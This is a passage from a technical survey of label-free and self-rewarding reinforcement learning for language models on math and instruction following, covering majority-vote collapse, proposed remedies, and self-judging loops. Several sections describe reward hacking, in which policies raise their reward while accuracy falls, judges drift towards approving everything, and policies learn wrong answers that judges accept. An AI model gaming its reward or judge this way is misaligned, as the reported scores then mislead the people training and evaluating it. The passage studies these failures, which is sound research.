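In theory, the reward permits collapse but doesn't by itself force it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches much the same result as the convergence theorem and adds that reward hacking follows if the favoured answer is wrong. When that answer is right, the same process makes the policy more accurate. The argument from the optimal policy doesn't rule out a good outcome either, because a perfect solver is also optimal. If a policy became one, all its solutions would earn the same reward, so the votes would not change it. Whether a run collapses depends on the model, the problems and the route that training takes.

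Some of the runs by He and colleagues didn't collapse. Training with self-certainty as the reward stayed stable under several of their variations, and it was the only reward that didn't lead to collapse when they added a KL penalty. A 1.5-billion-weight model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout majority-vote training, and runs on very small sets of problems also stayed stable. These runs are exceptions to "all methods eventually fail", but they might have collapsed later if training had continued. Most covered a single pass through the data or a few hundred updates, and the most stable combination of settings also seemed to train well for hundreds of updates before it collapsed.

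The range of models is narrow too. He and colleagues used one model with 1.7 billion weights for their main comparison of rewards, their other models had at most 8 billion, and the largest in any of these experiments had 14 billion. Being larger did not prevent collapse within that range, and in the pairs that He and colleagues compared, the larger model collapsed sooner. That trend may not continue in much larger models, whose majority answers would be correct on more of the same problems at the start of training.

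In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* still described the question of when training without labels works as unsettled. The evidence so far is too weak to call collapse inevitable. But it is sensible to expect one within one or two thousand updates for models of up to 14 billion weights that train on thousands of hard problems and keep voting on their own answers. For self-certainty and for much larger models, the runs are too few or too short to support a prediction.

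## What decides when collapse comes, and what delays it?

Collapse is much less likely with a small training set than with a large one. He et al. drew random subsets of DAPO containing between 32 and 16,384 problems and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each with majority-vote rewards. Each run made 600 updates with 32 problems per update, so each problem came up 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable. With 512 or more, the reward kept rising while agreeing less and less often with the answer key. Across three random seeds, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

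Hundreds of repetitions would normally cause overfitting, and the policy did overfit. Its reward on the 32 problems soon approached 1, meaning that it gave the same answer to a problem almost every time, but its accuracy on those problems stayed high. He and colleagues suggest that a small set teaches the policy isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.057 after 600 updates on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. The difference fits their explanation, but a collapsed policy will usually have moved further from the starting model, so the measurement can't show whether the movement caused the collapse or resulted from it.

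They also picked 32 problems on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of 64 votes. After 100 updates, every majority answer was still wrong, yet the policy's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. A small set can therefore be safe to train on even when nearly all its labels are wrong. The run doesn't show what caused the improvement, which could again be better formatting.

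Training on a small set of problems can avoid collapse, which helps test-time training because competition tests are short. When the same model trained on 40 AMC problems, its reward and accuracy rose and then levelled off, while a run on all of DAPO with the same batch size improved and then collapsed as usual. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. By the end, the policy gave the same answer on every attempt at nearly every problem. All its solutions to a problem then earned the same reward, so the weights stopped changing. On a large set, the policy keeps meeting new problems on which its solutions disagree, and the reward keeps pushing it towards agreement. The stable runs raised maj@32 only a little above the starting model's, with larger gains on the larger test sets.

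### Some models last longer than others

He and colleagues compared starting models by counting the updates before reward accuracy fell below 1%, a number they call the Model Collapse Step. They measured it for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, and separately trained each model on DAPO with the answer key. The models that took longer to collapse under majority votes also gained more on AIME 2024 from training with the answer key. He and colleagues therefore propose using the collapse step to choose a model for reinforcement learning with less compute. With settings that hasten collapse, the test used 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for the answer-key runs.

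The step as they define it requires an answer key, because reward accuracy compares each reward with the one the key would give, although they say the test needs no key. The correlation may also be less informative than it looks, because the seven models fall into two groups. With the fast settings, three collapsed after 14, 19 and 22 updates, and the other four after 112, 128, 172 and 195. A measure that only separated these two groups would still correlate with the gains.

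Earlier training on worked solutions seems to delay collapse. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates, while a version already fine-tuned on example responses improved for a while and collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no correct rewards left by update 200, unlike the stable model of similar size that had learned from a stronger model's solutions. In both pairs, the base model failed first and had started with higher entropy, meaning its output was less predictable.

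Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, found a similar ordering with other rewards. All their runs without an answer key eventually collapsed, so they kept the weights from the point where validation accuracy peaked. The table gives overall pass@1 on six benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Before | Token-entropy reward | Reward for short answers | Answer key |
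|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 44.4 | 44.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.9 | collapsed at once | collapsed at once | 26.4 |

The third model, a Llama trained on the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, improved briefly and then quickly collapsed. Training on good solutions evidently doesn't prevent collapse for every model and reward.

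The reward for short answers is minus the length of the solution, so it uses neither votes nor confidence. It still did best on both Qwen3 models, probably because they learned to finish before the length limit. If so, the differences between models in this table partly reflect how much each could gain by stopping sooner.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to describe how stable runs differ from failing ones. They sorted tokens into three groups by the policy's entropy when it wrote them. The low-entropy group is mostly digits and operators, the middle group includes words such as "let" and "so", and the high-entropy group includes words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". The average entropies of the three groups give a point in three-dimensional space at each stage of training, and these points form a path over the run. They measured the volume of the smallest convex shape containing the path,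 and they associate success with a moderate volume. A Qwen3-8B run that collapsed under a reward for longer answers had a volume of 0.006, and a Llama run that collapsed under token entropy had a volume of 8.125.

They call the geometry a metaphor, and so far it can describe a run only after its outcome is known, because the path of a successful run ends at its best validation score and that of a failed run ends where accuracy reaches zero.

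### Why more problems can make things worse

The convergence theorem can't explain why the number of problems matters. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Peize Ding models training as a race between sharpening on each problem and the drift of the shared parameter towards the same answer for every problem. Adding problems slows the sharpening but not the drift.

In the model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy answers plus on problem $i$ with probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, where

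$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The number $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, $v$ is common to all the problems, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each of them. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a preferred number or a habit of giving short answers. With three votes per problem, the average update to a problem is proportional to

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

which is positive when plus is the favourite and negative when minus is. Training then changes each problem at the rate

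$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all the problems. The first term is ordinary sharpening. It has $N$ in the denominator because each problem supplies only one part in $N$ of the training. The second term is the shared drift, which doesn't shrink as problems are added.

Suppose half the problems have a 60% chance of plus and the other half a 40% chance. Their pushes on $v$ cancel, so the drift is zero. If random variation in sampling then moves $v$ slightly and the chances become 65% and 45%, the first half pushes towards plus with a strength of 0.068 and the second half pushes towards minus with a strength of 0.024. The average, +0.022, moves $v$ further in the same direction. If the problems had started at 90% and 10%, the same shift in $z$ would have made the chances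 92% and 12%, and the average, about −0.009, would have pushed $v$ back.

A shared bias therefore grows while most problems are undecided, and shrinks once they are decided. The boundary lies at chances of 21% and 79%. What matters is how much the bias grows before the problems get past it. Ding shows that it grows by a factor of $e^\Lambda$, with

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F_0}$$

where $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest value of $F$ and $F_0$ is its value at the start. In simulations with real sampling noise, runs began to collapse when $\Lambda$ passed about 2.6, which is roughly a 14-fold growth of the bias. For problems whose favourite answer starts at 62%, $F_0$ is 0.058. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula puts the critical number of problems at about 510, and the simulations gave 536.

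That is close to the range in which He and colleagues saw training become unstable, but Ding chose the value of $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a language model, so the match is not evidence for the theory. The changes in the critical number are more informative. With $\lambda$ still at 0.1, it rose from 189 problems when the favourites started at 54% to 8,740 when they started at 75%. Above 79%, no simulated run collapsed. This fits the finding that models with higher starting entropy fail sooner. A 16-fold increase in batch size only roughly doubled the critical number.

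Ding then tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The network read six digits and had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. It trained briefly on correct answers, then on majority votes alone. Many runs collapsed to one answer for every input, more often when there were more training problems or the network was less certain at the start.

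In the key experiment, Ding removed the shared direction by running the network on each input, running it again with the two halves swapped, and subtracting the second output from the first. The subtraction cancels any change that raises the output on all inputs. None of these runs collapsed. When Ding added back an adjustable bias that moves all answers the same way, collapse returned and became more common as the bias got stronger. Almost every run collapsed once the bias moved the answer to a problem about as much as that problem's own updates did.

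The subtraction also builds in the fact that swapping the halves reverses the correct answer, and this alone could have kept training stable. That is unlikely, because collapse was restored with the subtraction still in place. The experiment is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse in a network.

The theory is much worse at predicting which networks will collapse. Predictions based on measurements of the starting network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network seemed to have almost no undecided problems, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The predictions fail partly because training changes how strongly problems affect one another. Settling one problem can also make the policy surer of the answers it already prefers on others, whether or not they are correct. The model predicts that this effect, if strong enough, prevents collapse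 with any number of problems. Nobody has yet measured either effect in a pretrained language model, and Ding calls doing so the most important next step.

### Would a constant answer still pay?

If a policy that always answers 1 would still earn the full reward under a remedy, the remedy can only slow the approach to that policy.

**Early stopping.** Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and tracked the policy's accuracy on them during training. In the run that later collapsed, accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC peaked at nearly the same update as accuracy on the set-aside problems, so stopping at that point gave close to the best result on all of them. Giving the same answer to every problem would still earn full reward, but training ends before the policy learns to do so. The method is dependable and takes little extra work, but it needs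 a small set of problems with known answers.

**Labels from the fixed starting model.** The same researchers labeled each problem once, by majority vote among the starting model's answers, and kept those labels throughout training. A policy that always answers 1 then earns a reward only on problems whose label is 1. This removes the incentive to make the answers agree, although the policy is still rewarded for learning wrong labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with fresh votes. Fixed labels may not always prevent collapse, since accuracy fell to zero in the run where He and colleagues computed the rewards only once. The runs used different models and training algorithms, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

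**A slowly updated teacher.** Fixed labels can't improve when the policy does. *Co-rewarding* tries to get both benefits by taking the votes from a teacher, a second copy of the model that follows the policy at a distance:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$$

The value of $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during the run. At first, each update moves the teacher's weights 1% of the way toward the policy's, so the teacher lags by roughly 100 updates. By the end, the teacher barely changes. The table compares the result with other sources of labels, for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems. All figures are percentages.

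| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 20.9 | 3.8 | 27.8 |
| Votes of the current policy | 78.6 | 50.0 | 11.3 | 91.7 |
| Votes across rephrased questions | 78.4 | 51.2 | 11.9 | 88.0 |
| Votes of the fixed starting model | 78.0 | 51.7 | 15.9 | 88.4 |
| Votes of the slow teacher | 80.6 | 54.4 | 16.4 | 94.0 |
| Answer key | 86.6 | 61.8 | 24.6 | 87.2 |

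The score for the current policy's votes was presumably measured before the policy collapsed, because the accuracy of its labels later fell almost to zero. The slow teacher's labels became more accurate during training, while the accuracy of the fixed model's labels barely changed. On the three competition tests, the slow teacher did better than every other source of labels except the answer key, which was well ahead. Much of the high GSM8K score probably comes from better formatting, since the model started at only 27.8%.

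A constant answer could still earn full reward once the teacher had learned it too. The teacher's lag keeps the policy from changing its own labels quickly, so a bad behavior has to persist for many updates before it earns reward. The published curves cover only about 300 updates, too few to show whether the method prevents collapse or only postpones it.

**Votes across rephrased questions.** The other version of *Co-rewarding* uses a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rephrase each question. The majority answer to the rephrased question becomes the label for the original, and vice versa. A wrong answer that depends on the wording then loses its reward. But a policy that answers 1 to both versions still earns the full reward, so this method can delay collapse but not prevent it. In line with this, training was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO.

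Exchanging labels improved accuracy more than adding the extra questions alone. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 46.8% on MATH-500 when it trained on votes for the original MATH questions, 48.0% when the rewritten questions were added with their own votes, and 50.2% when each version of a question was given the other's label. Some of the benefit may still come from the larger model that wrote the new questions.

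**Easier problems.** Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. They measured difficulty either by how often the starting model solved a problem or by how strongly its votes agreed. The second method needs no answer key. Training didn't collapse with either selection in three passes. Those passes took nearly 1,100 updates, about twice as many as the policy needed to peak on the full set, and its accuracy by then was comparable to that of answer-key training on all of DAPO. Qwen3-14B-Base also stayed stable on the same problems.

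The set is more than ten times the size at which Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed, so no single number of problems is safe for every model and dataset. In Ding's model, a policy that is already confident on a problem has little tendency to amplify a shared bias, which may explain the difference. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little to gain from more agreement. The constant answer still receives the full reward, and they say that collapse could come with longer training.

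**A reward for varied answers across problems.** Ding's theory suggests a more direct remedy, a bonus for keeping the policy's answers balanced over each batch of problems. Giving one answer to everything then lowers the reward, and in the simulations a large enough bonus stopped collapse without slowing the sharpening of individual problems. In the Transformer, the bonus also stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network settled on a different rule, unrelated to the task, that gave both answers equally often, so the bonus did not discourage it.

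### Keeping other answers alive

A policy can also lose its correct minority answers long before its accuracy falls. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base had a pass@1 of 10.0% and a pass@16 of 32.4% on AIME 2024 before training, and that both were 16.7% after TTRL on the same questions. The trained model solved five of the 30 problems every time and the other 25 never, although before training it had solved about ten within 16 attempts.

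Their method, EVOL-RL, keeps the majority vote but adds a reward for unusual reasoning. A separate program turns each solution's text into a vector and measures how similar it is to the other solutions. The resulting novelty score $\tilde u$ runs from 0 to 1 within the majority group and within the minority group, and the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u & \text{if the answer is the majority answer}\\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u & \text{if it is another answer}\\ -1 & \text{if there is no valid answer}\end{cases}$$

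The least original majority solution gets 0.5 and the most original minority solution gets −0.5, so a majority solution always scores higher than a minority one, however original either is. EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for token entropy and raises GRPO's upper clipping limit, so that rare solutions with high rewards can become more probable. Zhou and colleagues compared it with other methods under the same settings, training Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 and testing the model on two other question sets.

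| Method | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@16 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.0 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 10.0 | 28.0 | 7.2 | 29.9 |
| EMPO | 11.8 | 31.6 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Votes across rephrased questions | 13.6 | 25.9 | 10.5 | 30.3 |
| EVOL-RL | 19.0 | 43.2 | 16.1 | 41.9 |

Only EVOL-RL clearly raised both measures on both tests. The novelty reward contributed to these gains, since pass@16 on AIME 2025 fell to 34.8% without it. Removing the entropy bonus lowered pass@16 about as much, to 34.3%. When the model trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems instead, the entropy bonus mattered far more than the novelty reward.

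EVOL-RL doesn't remove the incentive to agree on a wrong answer, because every majority solution still earns more than every minority one. It may not discourage nonsense either. Responses made of stray words and a boxed 1 would all belong to the majority and look very different from one another, so the formula wouldn't penalize them.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how strong exploration must be to prevent collapse on a single problem. Exploration here means any term that keeps the policy spread over several answers, and a problem has collapsed when nearly all the samples give one answer, even a correct one. The policy always settles on one answer if exploration is weaker than a lower threshold, and always stays spread out if it is stronger than an upper threshold. Between the two, the outcome depends on where the policy starts.

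In their simplest case, the reward is the chance that another sample agrees, and exploration pulls the policy towards giving each of $n$ answers equally often. The boundaries are then $1/n$ and $n/(4(n-1))$, or 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers. Between them, a policy whose leading answer has a probability $M$ below one half stays spread out if the strength exceeds

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

when the other answers are equally likely. For ten answers this is 0.18 if the leader starts at 20% and 0.27 if it starts at 40%, so prevention is easier early in training. Raising the sampling temperature doesn't help in this analysis, because it changes only how fast the policy settles.

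A bonus for rare answers has an equally simple threshold. Suppose an answer given by $N_a$ of the $G$ samples earns an extra $c\ln(G/N_a)$ on top of the majority-vote reward. When all but one of the samples agree, the lone dissenter gets $c\ln G$ and the others get $1 + c\ln\frac{G}{G-1}$. The dissenter does better if

$$c > \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

which is 0.51 for groups of eight. This holds if the bonus joins the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With seven rewards of 1 and one of 0, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing only the majority-vote reward triples the gap that the bonus has to overcome. A bonus added afterwards would have to exceed 1.55 in this situation. For a policy that is still spread over many answers, 1.38 is enough.

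Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the starting model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 updates without a bonus, the model had settled on one answer for 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced that share to 2% or less, but adding the same bonus after the division made almost no difference.

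A strong enough bonus, added in the right place, removes the incentive for complete agreement. It can keep a correct minority answer available, but it treats all answers alike, and Hwang and Hwang prove that in their single-problem model such a bonus never changes which answer is the most probable.

The bonus removed most of the gain in single-sample accuracy. Pass@1 was 35.4% before training, 48.1% after ordinary majority-vote training and 36.5% after training with the bonus. Pass@32 was higher with the bonus, at 71.0% compared with 56.1% for ordinary training, but the extra correct answers are useful only if something can pick them out. When a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps chose among 32 solutions, it reached 56.9% with the bonus, 52.6% with ordinary training and 60.3% with the untrained model.

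## What changes when the model writes verdicts on its own solutions?

A written verdict can favour a correct minority answer because it depends on what a solution contains, not on how many samples agree with it. In the earlier problem, the policy gives its favourite answer 40% of the time and a second answer 30% of the time. If the second answer is correct, and a judge approves 90% of the solutions that end in it and 20% of those that end in the favourite, one ideal update with $\beta = 1$ makes the correct answer about 1.5 times as common as the favourite, whereas a majority vote would have made the correct answer rarer.

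The convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover verdicts. Training strengthens whatever the judge approves, so the outcome depends on which mistakes the judge makes and whether the judge changes during training.

### Preference pairs from the model's own scores

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model write several responses to each instruction and score them against a written rubric. The best and worst responses became a preference pair. Direct preference optimization then updated the weights to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The updated model wrote and scored the next batch, so the judge shared the policy's weights but stayed fixed within each round. The model became better at following general instructions but gained little in mathematics.

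*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reported that the same loop could even lower scores on mathematical reasoning. In the paper's method, the model judges candidate next steps instead of whole solutions and learns from pairs of steps, so a wrong ending no longer lowers the score of a sound first half.

### A judge that never changes

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) dropped the preference pairs and used verdicts directly as rewards for GRPO. Their policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was a frozen copy of the same model that marked each solution correct or incorrect without a reference answer. They gave the judge only the text inside the answer tags, so that the policy couldn't sway it with commentary. But without the reasoning, the judge will miss a Miracle Step, just as an answer key does.

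The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is $(7 \times 5 + 3)/2$. Finding a solution takes some searching, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic, so a model should be better at judging solutions than at finding them.

The wording of the judge's instructions mattered a great deal. Simonds and colleagues tried four increasingly explicit prompts and used a program to measure the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. Early in training, that share approached its upper limit with all four prompts. It later dropped sharply with three of them, because the policy had learned to give kinds of invalid answer that the instructions didn't rule out. The judge's reward then stopped tracking the true reward, and the policy scored poorly on the puzzles. The share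 stayed high only with the most explicit prompt. Training with that prompt improved on the starting model by about 20%, the same as training with the program as judge, and solutions grew longer at a similar rate in both runs.

The successful run used no correct answers as rewards, but the researchers had developed the prompt over several attempts to reduce false approvals, which they identified with the program. Outside information therefore influenced the run through the choice of prompt. On a task without such a program, they could have seen that all four rewards were rising but not which one to trust.

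### How a fixed judge becomes less reliable

A judge with fixed weights can reject most wrong solutions at the start of training and few of them later, because the wrong solutions change. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are correct, 49% contain ordinary mistakes and 1% are wrong in an unusual way. Suppose also that the judge approves 90% of the correct solutions, 5% of those with ordinary mistakes and all of the unusual ones. The table follows the policy through ideal updates with $\beta = 1$, which are much larger than real ones.

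| Updates | Correct solutions | Unusual wrong solutions | Average reward | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.48 | 93% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 0.89 | 28% |
| 20 | 87% | 13% | 0.91 | 0% |
| 40 | 48% | 52% | 0.95 | 0% |
| 60 | 11% | 89% | 0.99 | 0% |

Accuracy almost doubles and then falls far below where it started, while the reward rises throughout. Although the judge never changes, a false-approval rate measured before training can soon be badly out of date, because training removes the mistakes that the judge catches and leaves the ones it misses. In this example, stopping at the fifth update would produce a much better model, but waiting for the reward to level off would ruin the model.

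Simonds and colleagues saw a milder version of this on integration problems with known solutions. The judge's false approval and false rejection rates were each roughly 10%. False approvals rose gradually during training, but the policy kept improving on both training and test problems. Some of the apparent false approvals were probably correct answers in a format that SymPy, the checking software, couldn't read. Formatting also lowered the starting score, which was 54% once the researchers allowed for it.

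A policy can learn from a judge this noisy, and the earlier covariance formula shows how much. Suppose a proportion $p$ of the solutions to a problem are correct, and the judge approves a proportion $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones. If its errors are random within each group, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, c) = p(1-p)(t-f)$$

A judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ gives 80% as much improvement per small update as an answer key, which has $t = 1$ and $f = 0$. Random errors slow the training without changing its direction, as long as $t$ is larger than $f$. The damage in the table comes instead from errors that always favour the same kind of wrong solution.

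### The closed loop and its ceiling

In one experiment, Simonds and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B write its own practice problems, using LADDER, their method for generating variants of a problem at different levels of difficulty. They tested the model on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. Its score rose to 43%, which they describe as an 8% improvement over the starting model, and then levelled off.

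They point out that this beats the 42% scored by OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, but the exam has only 20 questions, so the two scores are effectively tied. The 9,000 practice problems were also modelled on that exam. As with TTRL on the AIME, the result mainly shows how well a model can prepare for a known test.

Simonds and colleagues suspect that the fixed judge caused the plateau and suggest updating the judge together with the policy. A better judge helped in another of their experiments, which used a different policy. With GPT-4o as its judge, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 50% to 67% on the exam and was still improving when the researchers stopped to save money. GPT-4o solved fewer of the problems than the policy did before training, so a judge need not be the better solver. GPT-4o was also less sensitive to the wording of its instructions and harder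 to exploit. But it is another company's model, so the experiment no longer involved self-grading.

Agnihotri and Kapoor got useful rewards from a separate frozen judge, and calibrating it wasn't essential. An uncalibrated judge built on the same underlying model raised MATH-500 accuracy by 3.35 points, which is within noise of the calibrated judge's gain.

### Two ways to raise the reward

Updating the judge might remove the ceiling, but it also opens a second route to a higher reward. Let $R_\phi(x,y)$ be the probability that a judge with weights $\phi$ approves solution $y$ to problem $x$. The average reward depends on both sets of weights:

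$$J(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R_\phi(x,y)\right]$$

With a frozen judge, $\phi$ is constant, and the policy can gain only by writing solutions that the judge already approves. With a shared-weight judge, $\phi = \theta$, and the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

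The first term makes approved solutions more common. The second makes the judge more generous to the solutions that the policy already writes.

Suppose half of the policy's solutions are correct, and the judge approves 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The average reward is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. Raising accuracy to 70% increases the reward to 0.69. Leaving accuracy at 50% but approving 48% of the wrong solutions produces the same reward, and is probably much easier to learn, since it requires no mathematics.

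Leniency also reduces how much accuracy adds to the reward. An extra percentage point of accuracy adds $(t-f)/100$, which is 0.007 before the judge becomes more lenient and 0.0042 afterwards. When the judge approves everything, accuracy adds nothing. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls this end state always-yes collapse and the mechanism behind it gradient coupling.

Whether training follows the second term depends on which tokens it reinforces. GRPO treats the reward as a fixed number. If it updates only the probabilities of the solution's tokens, the judge changes as a side effect and could become stricter as easily as more lenient. But the model also writes the judge's verdict. If training reinforces the verdict's tokens with the same reward, a "yes" gets a higher reward than a "no" whatever the solution contains, and the model learns to write "yes". Dash and colleagues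 describe their unprotected run as training both roles jointly on the judge's own reward, which would make training follow the second term.

They also describe a problem called correlated priors, which arises even if the judge never changes. A judge that begins as a copy of the policy shares its tendencies and errors, so it is likely to accept the wrong solutions that the policy writes most readily. The judge can therefore do well on a standard set of solutions by other writers and still do badly on the policy's own, which are the only ones that matter for training. Freezing the judge removes gradient coupling but doesn't fix this problem.

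### Always-yes collapse in Soft-SVeRL

Dash and colleagues at Cohere tested self-verification on instruction following, not mathematics. Their prompts include requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions, which the judge answered one at a time. In the simplest version, the reward is the proportion of items the judge approves, so a response that meets two of three requirements gets a reward of 2/3.

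The policy was Command R7B, a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. It initially scored 73.9% on IFEval, a test in which a program grades responses to 541 prompts. When the model judged its own training responses without any safeguard, its IFEval score fell to 55.1% over 400 training steps while the measured reward improved.

Those two curves alone don't prove that the judge became lenient, because the table above shows the same pattern with a judge that never changes. In a separate run with a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, the policy was at 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it began. The copy's weaknesses evidently weren't enough to ruin the policy in that time, so the shared weights are the likelier cause of the fall. The comparison isn't exact, since the run with shared weights was twice as long.

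Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge didn't help either, but stronger frozen judges did help with the same checklists and number of steps. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B brought the policy to 82.4%, and GPT-OSS-120B brought it to 84.0%. Command R7B seems to have had almost no generation-verification gap on this task, so even a stable version of its own judgment could do little to improve it.

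A judge doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful, though. When GPT-OSS-20B judged whole responses without a checklist, it approved 47.7% of those that passed the program's check and 33.8% of those that failed, a difference of only 14 percentage points. Training on its verdicts still raised IFEval to 80.8%, compared with 84.2% using checklists. This fits the formula, in which any positive $t - f$ raises accuracy. Dash and colleagues add that the judge may have been more accurate than these figures suggest, because it could also reject responses for content faults that the program doesn't check.

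### What it took to keep the judge honest

Dash and colleagues combined three safeguards for the shared-weight judge. The judge answers each checklist question several times, so a single odd verdict counts for less. It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels and on recent responses from the policy. These responses have no known labels, so the judge's own repeated answers supply pseudo-labels. With eight answers, six or more approvals make a positive example, three or fewer make a negative one, and four or five exclude the item.

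The remaining safeguard penalizes approval. It applies only to responses that failed the checklist overall, on items that received at least one "yes". In effect, it reverses the second term of the gradient for those items. Applying the penalty everywhere would also discourage deserved approvals, and setting it too high hindered the policy's learning.

| Safeguards | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
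| None, before training | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, 3 verdicts per item, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Recent responses from the policy added | 76.3% |
| 8 verdicts per item instead of 3 | 77.0% |

Each improvement between the trained versions amounts to about four prompts out of 541, so it is hard to tell which safeguards mattered. The total gain of 3.1 points is more convincing, but it is much smaller than the 8.5 points from a frozen GPT-OSS-20B.

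The 77.0% and 55.1% results are also not directly comparable, because the protected runs lasted 100 steps and the unprotected run lasted 400. The protected judge was therefore not tested in the later part of training, when a slow drift towards leniency would do most of its harm. The judge also learned from labelled examples, so the method uses outside supervision. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that they assume access to such examples and that they tested one size of model on one kind of task.

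### Is there a mathematical counterpart?

In several experiments on reasoning problems, approval has also risen without a matching rise in accuracy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, under conditions that suppressed their reasoning. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. This is reward hacking without collapse, since accuracy did not fall.

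The figures imply that the judge was unreliable from the beginning. To approve 72% of all answers before training, it must have approved at least 65% of the wrong ones, even if it approved every correct one. By the end, it must have approved at least 92% of wrong answers. The difference $t - f$ was therefore at most 0.35 at the start and 0.08 at the end, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from.

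Zhou also proves that the gap between approval and accuracy is at most 1 minus accuracy, because approval can't exceed 100%. At 20% accuracy the largest possible gap is 80 points, and training widened the actual gap from 52 points to 74. A policy that is right 95% of the time can have a gap of at most 5 points, so this kind of hacking is mainly a danger on problems that the model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where an answer key is hardest to get.

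However, the wrong answers also got past judges from the Llama and Gemma families, whose weights had no part in the training, and a strict panel of judges from three families still accepted 55% of them. So this is not clearly always-yes collapse through gradient coupling. The policy must have learned to write errors that language models in general accept, and a frozen judge would probably have approved many of them too. Telling the judges to recompute the answer, using stronger judges, and training against the whole panel all failed to solve the problem.

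Changing how the reward used the judge did work. Zhou argues that the trouble comes from letting the judge see the answer it is asked to judge, which anchors its judgment. A reward designed to remove this anchoring kept false approvals at zero during training. The weakness therefore lies partly in what developers ask the judge, not only in the judge's knowledge of mathematics.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that judges given instructions but no training for the job are easy to exploit in mathematics. The policies won undeserved approval with ordinary wrong solutions rather than clever tricks. This problem is harder than the one in Simonds and colleagues' Countdown runs, where a more explicit prompt closed the loopholes, because no rule about format can exclude a solution whose only fault is that it is wrong.

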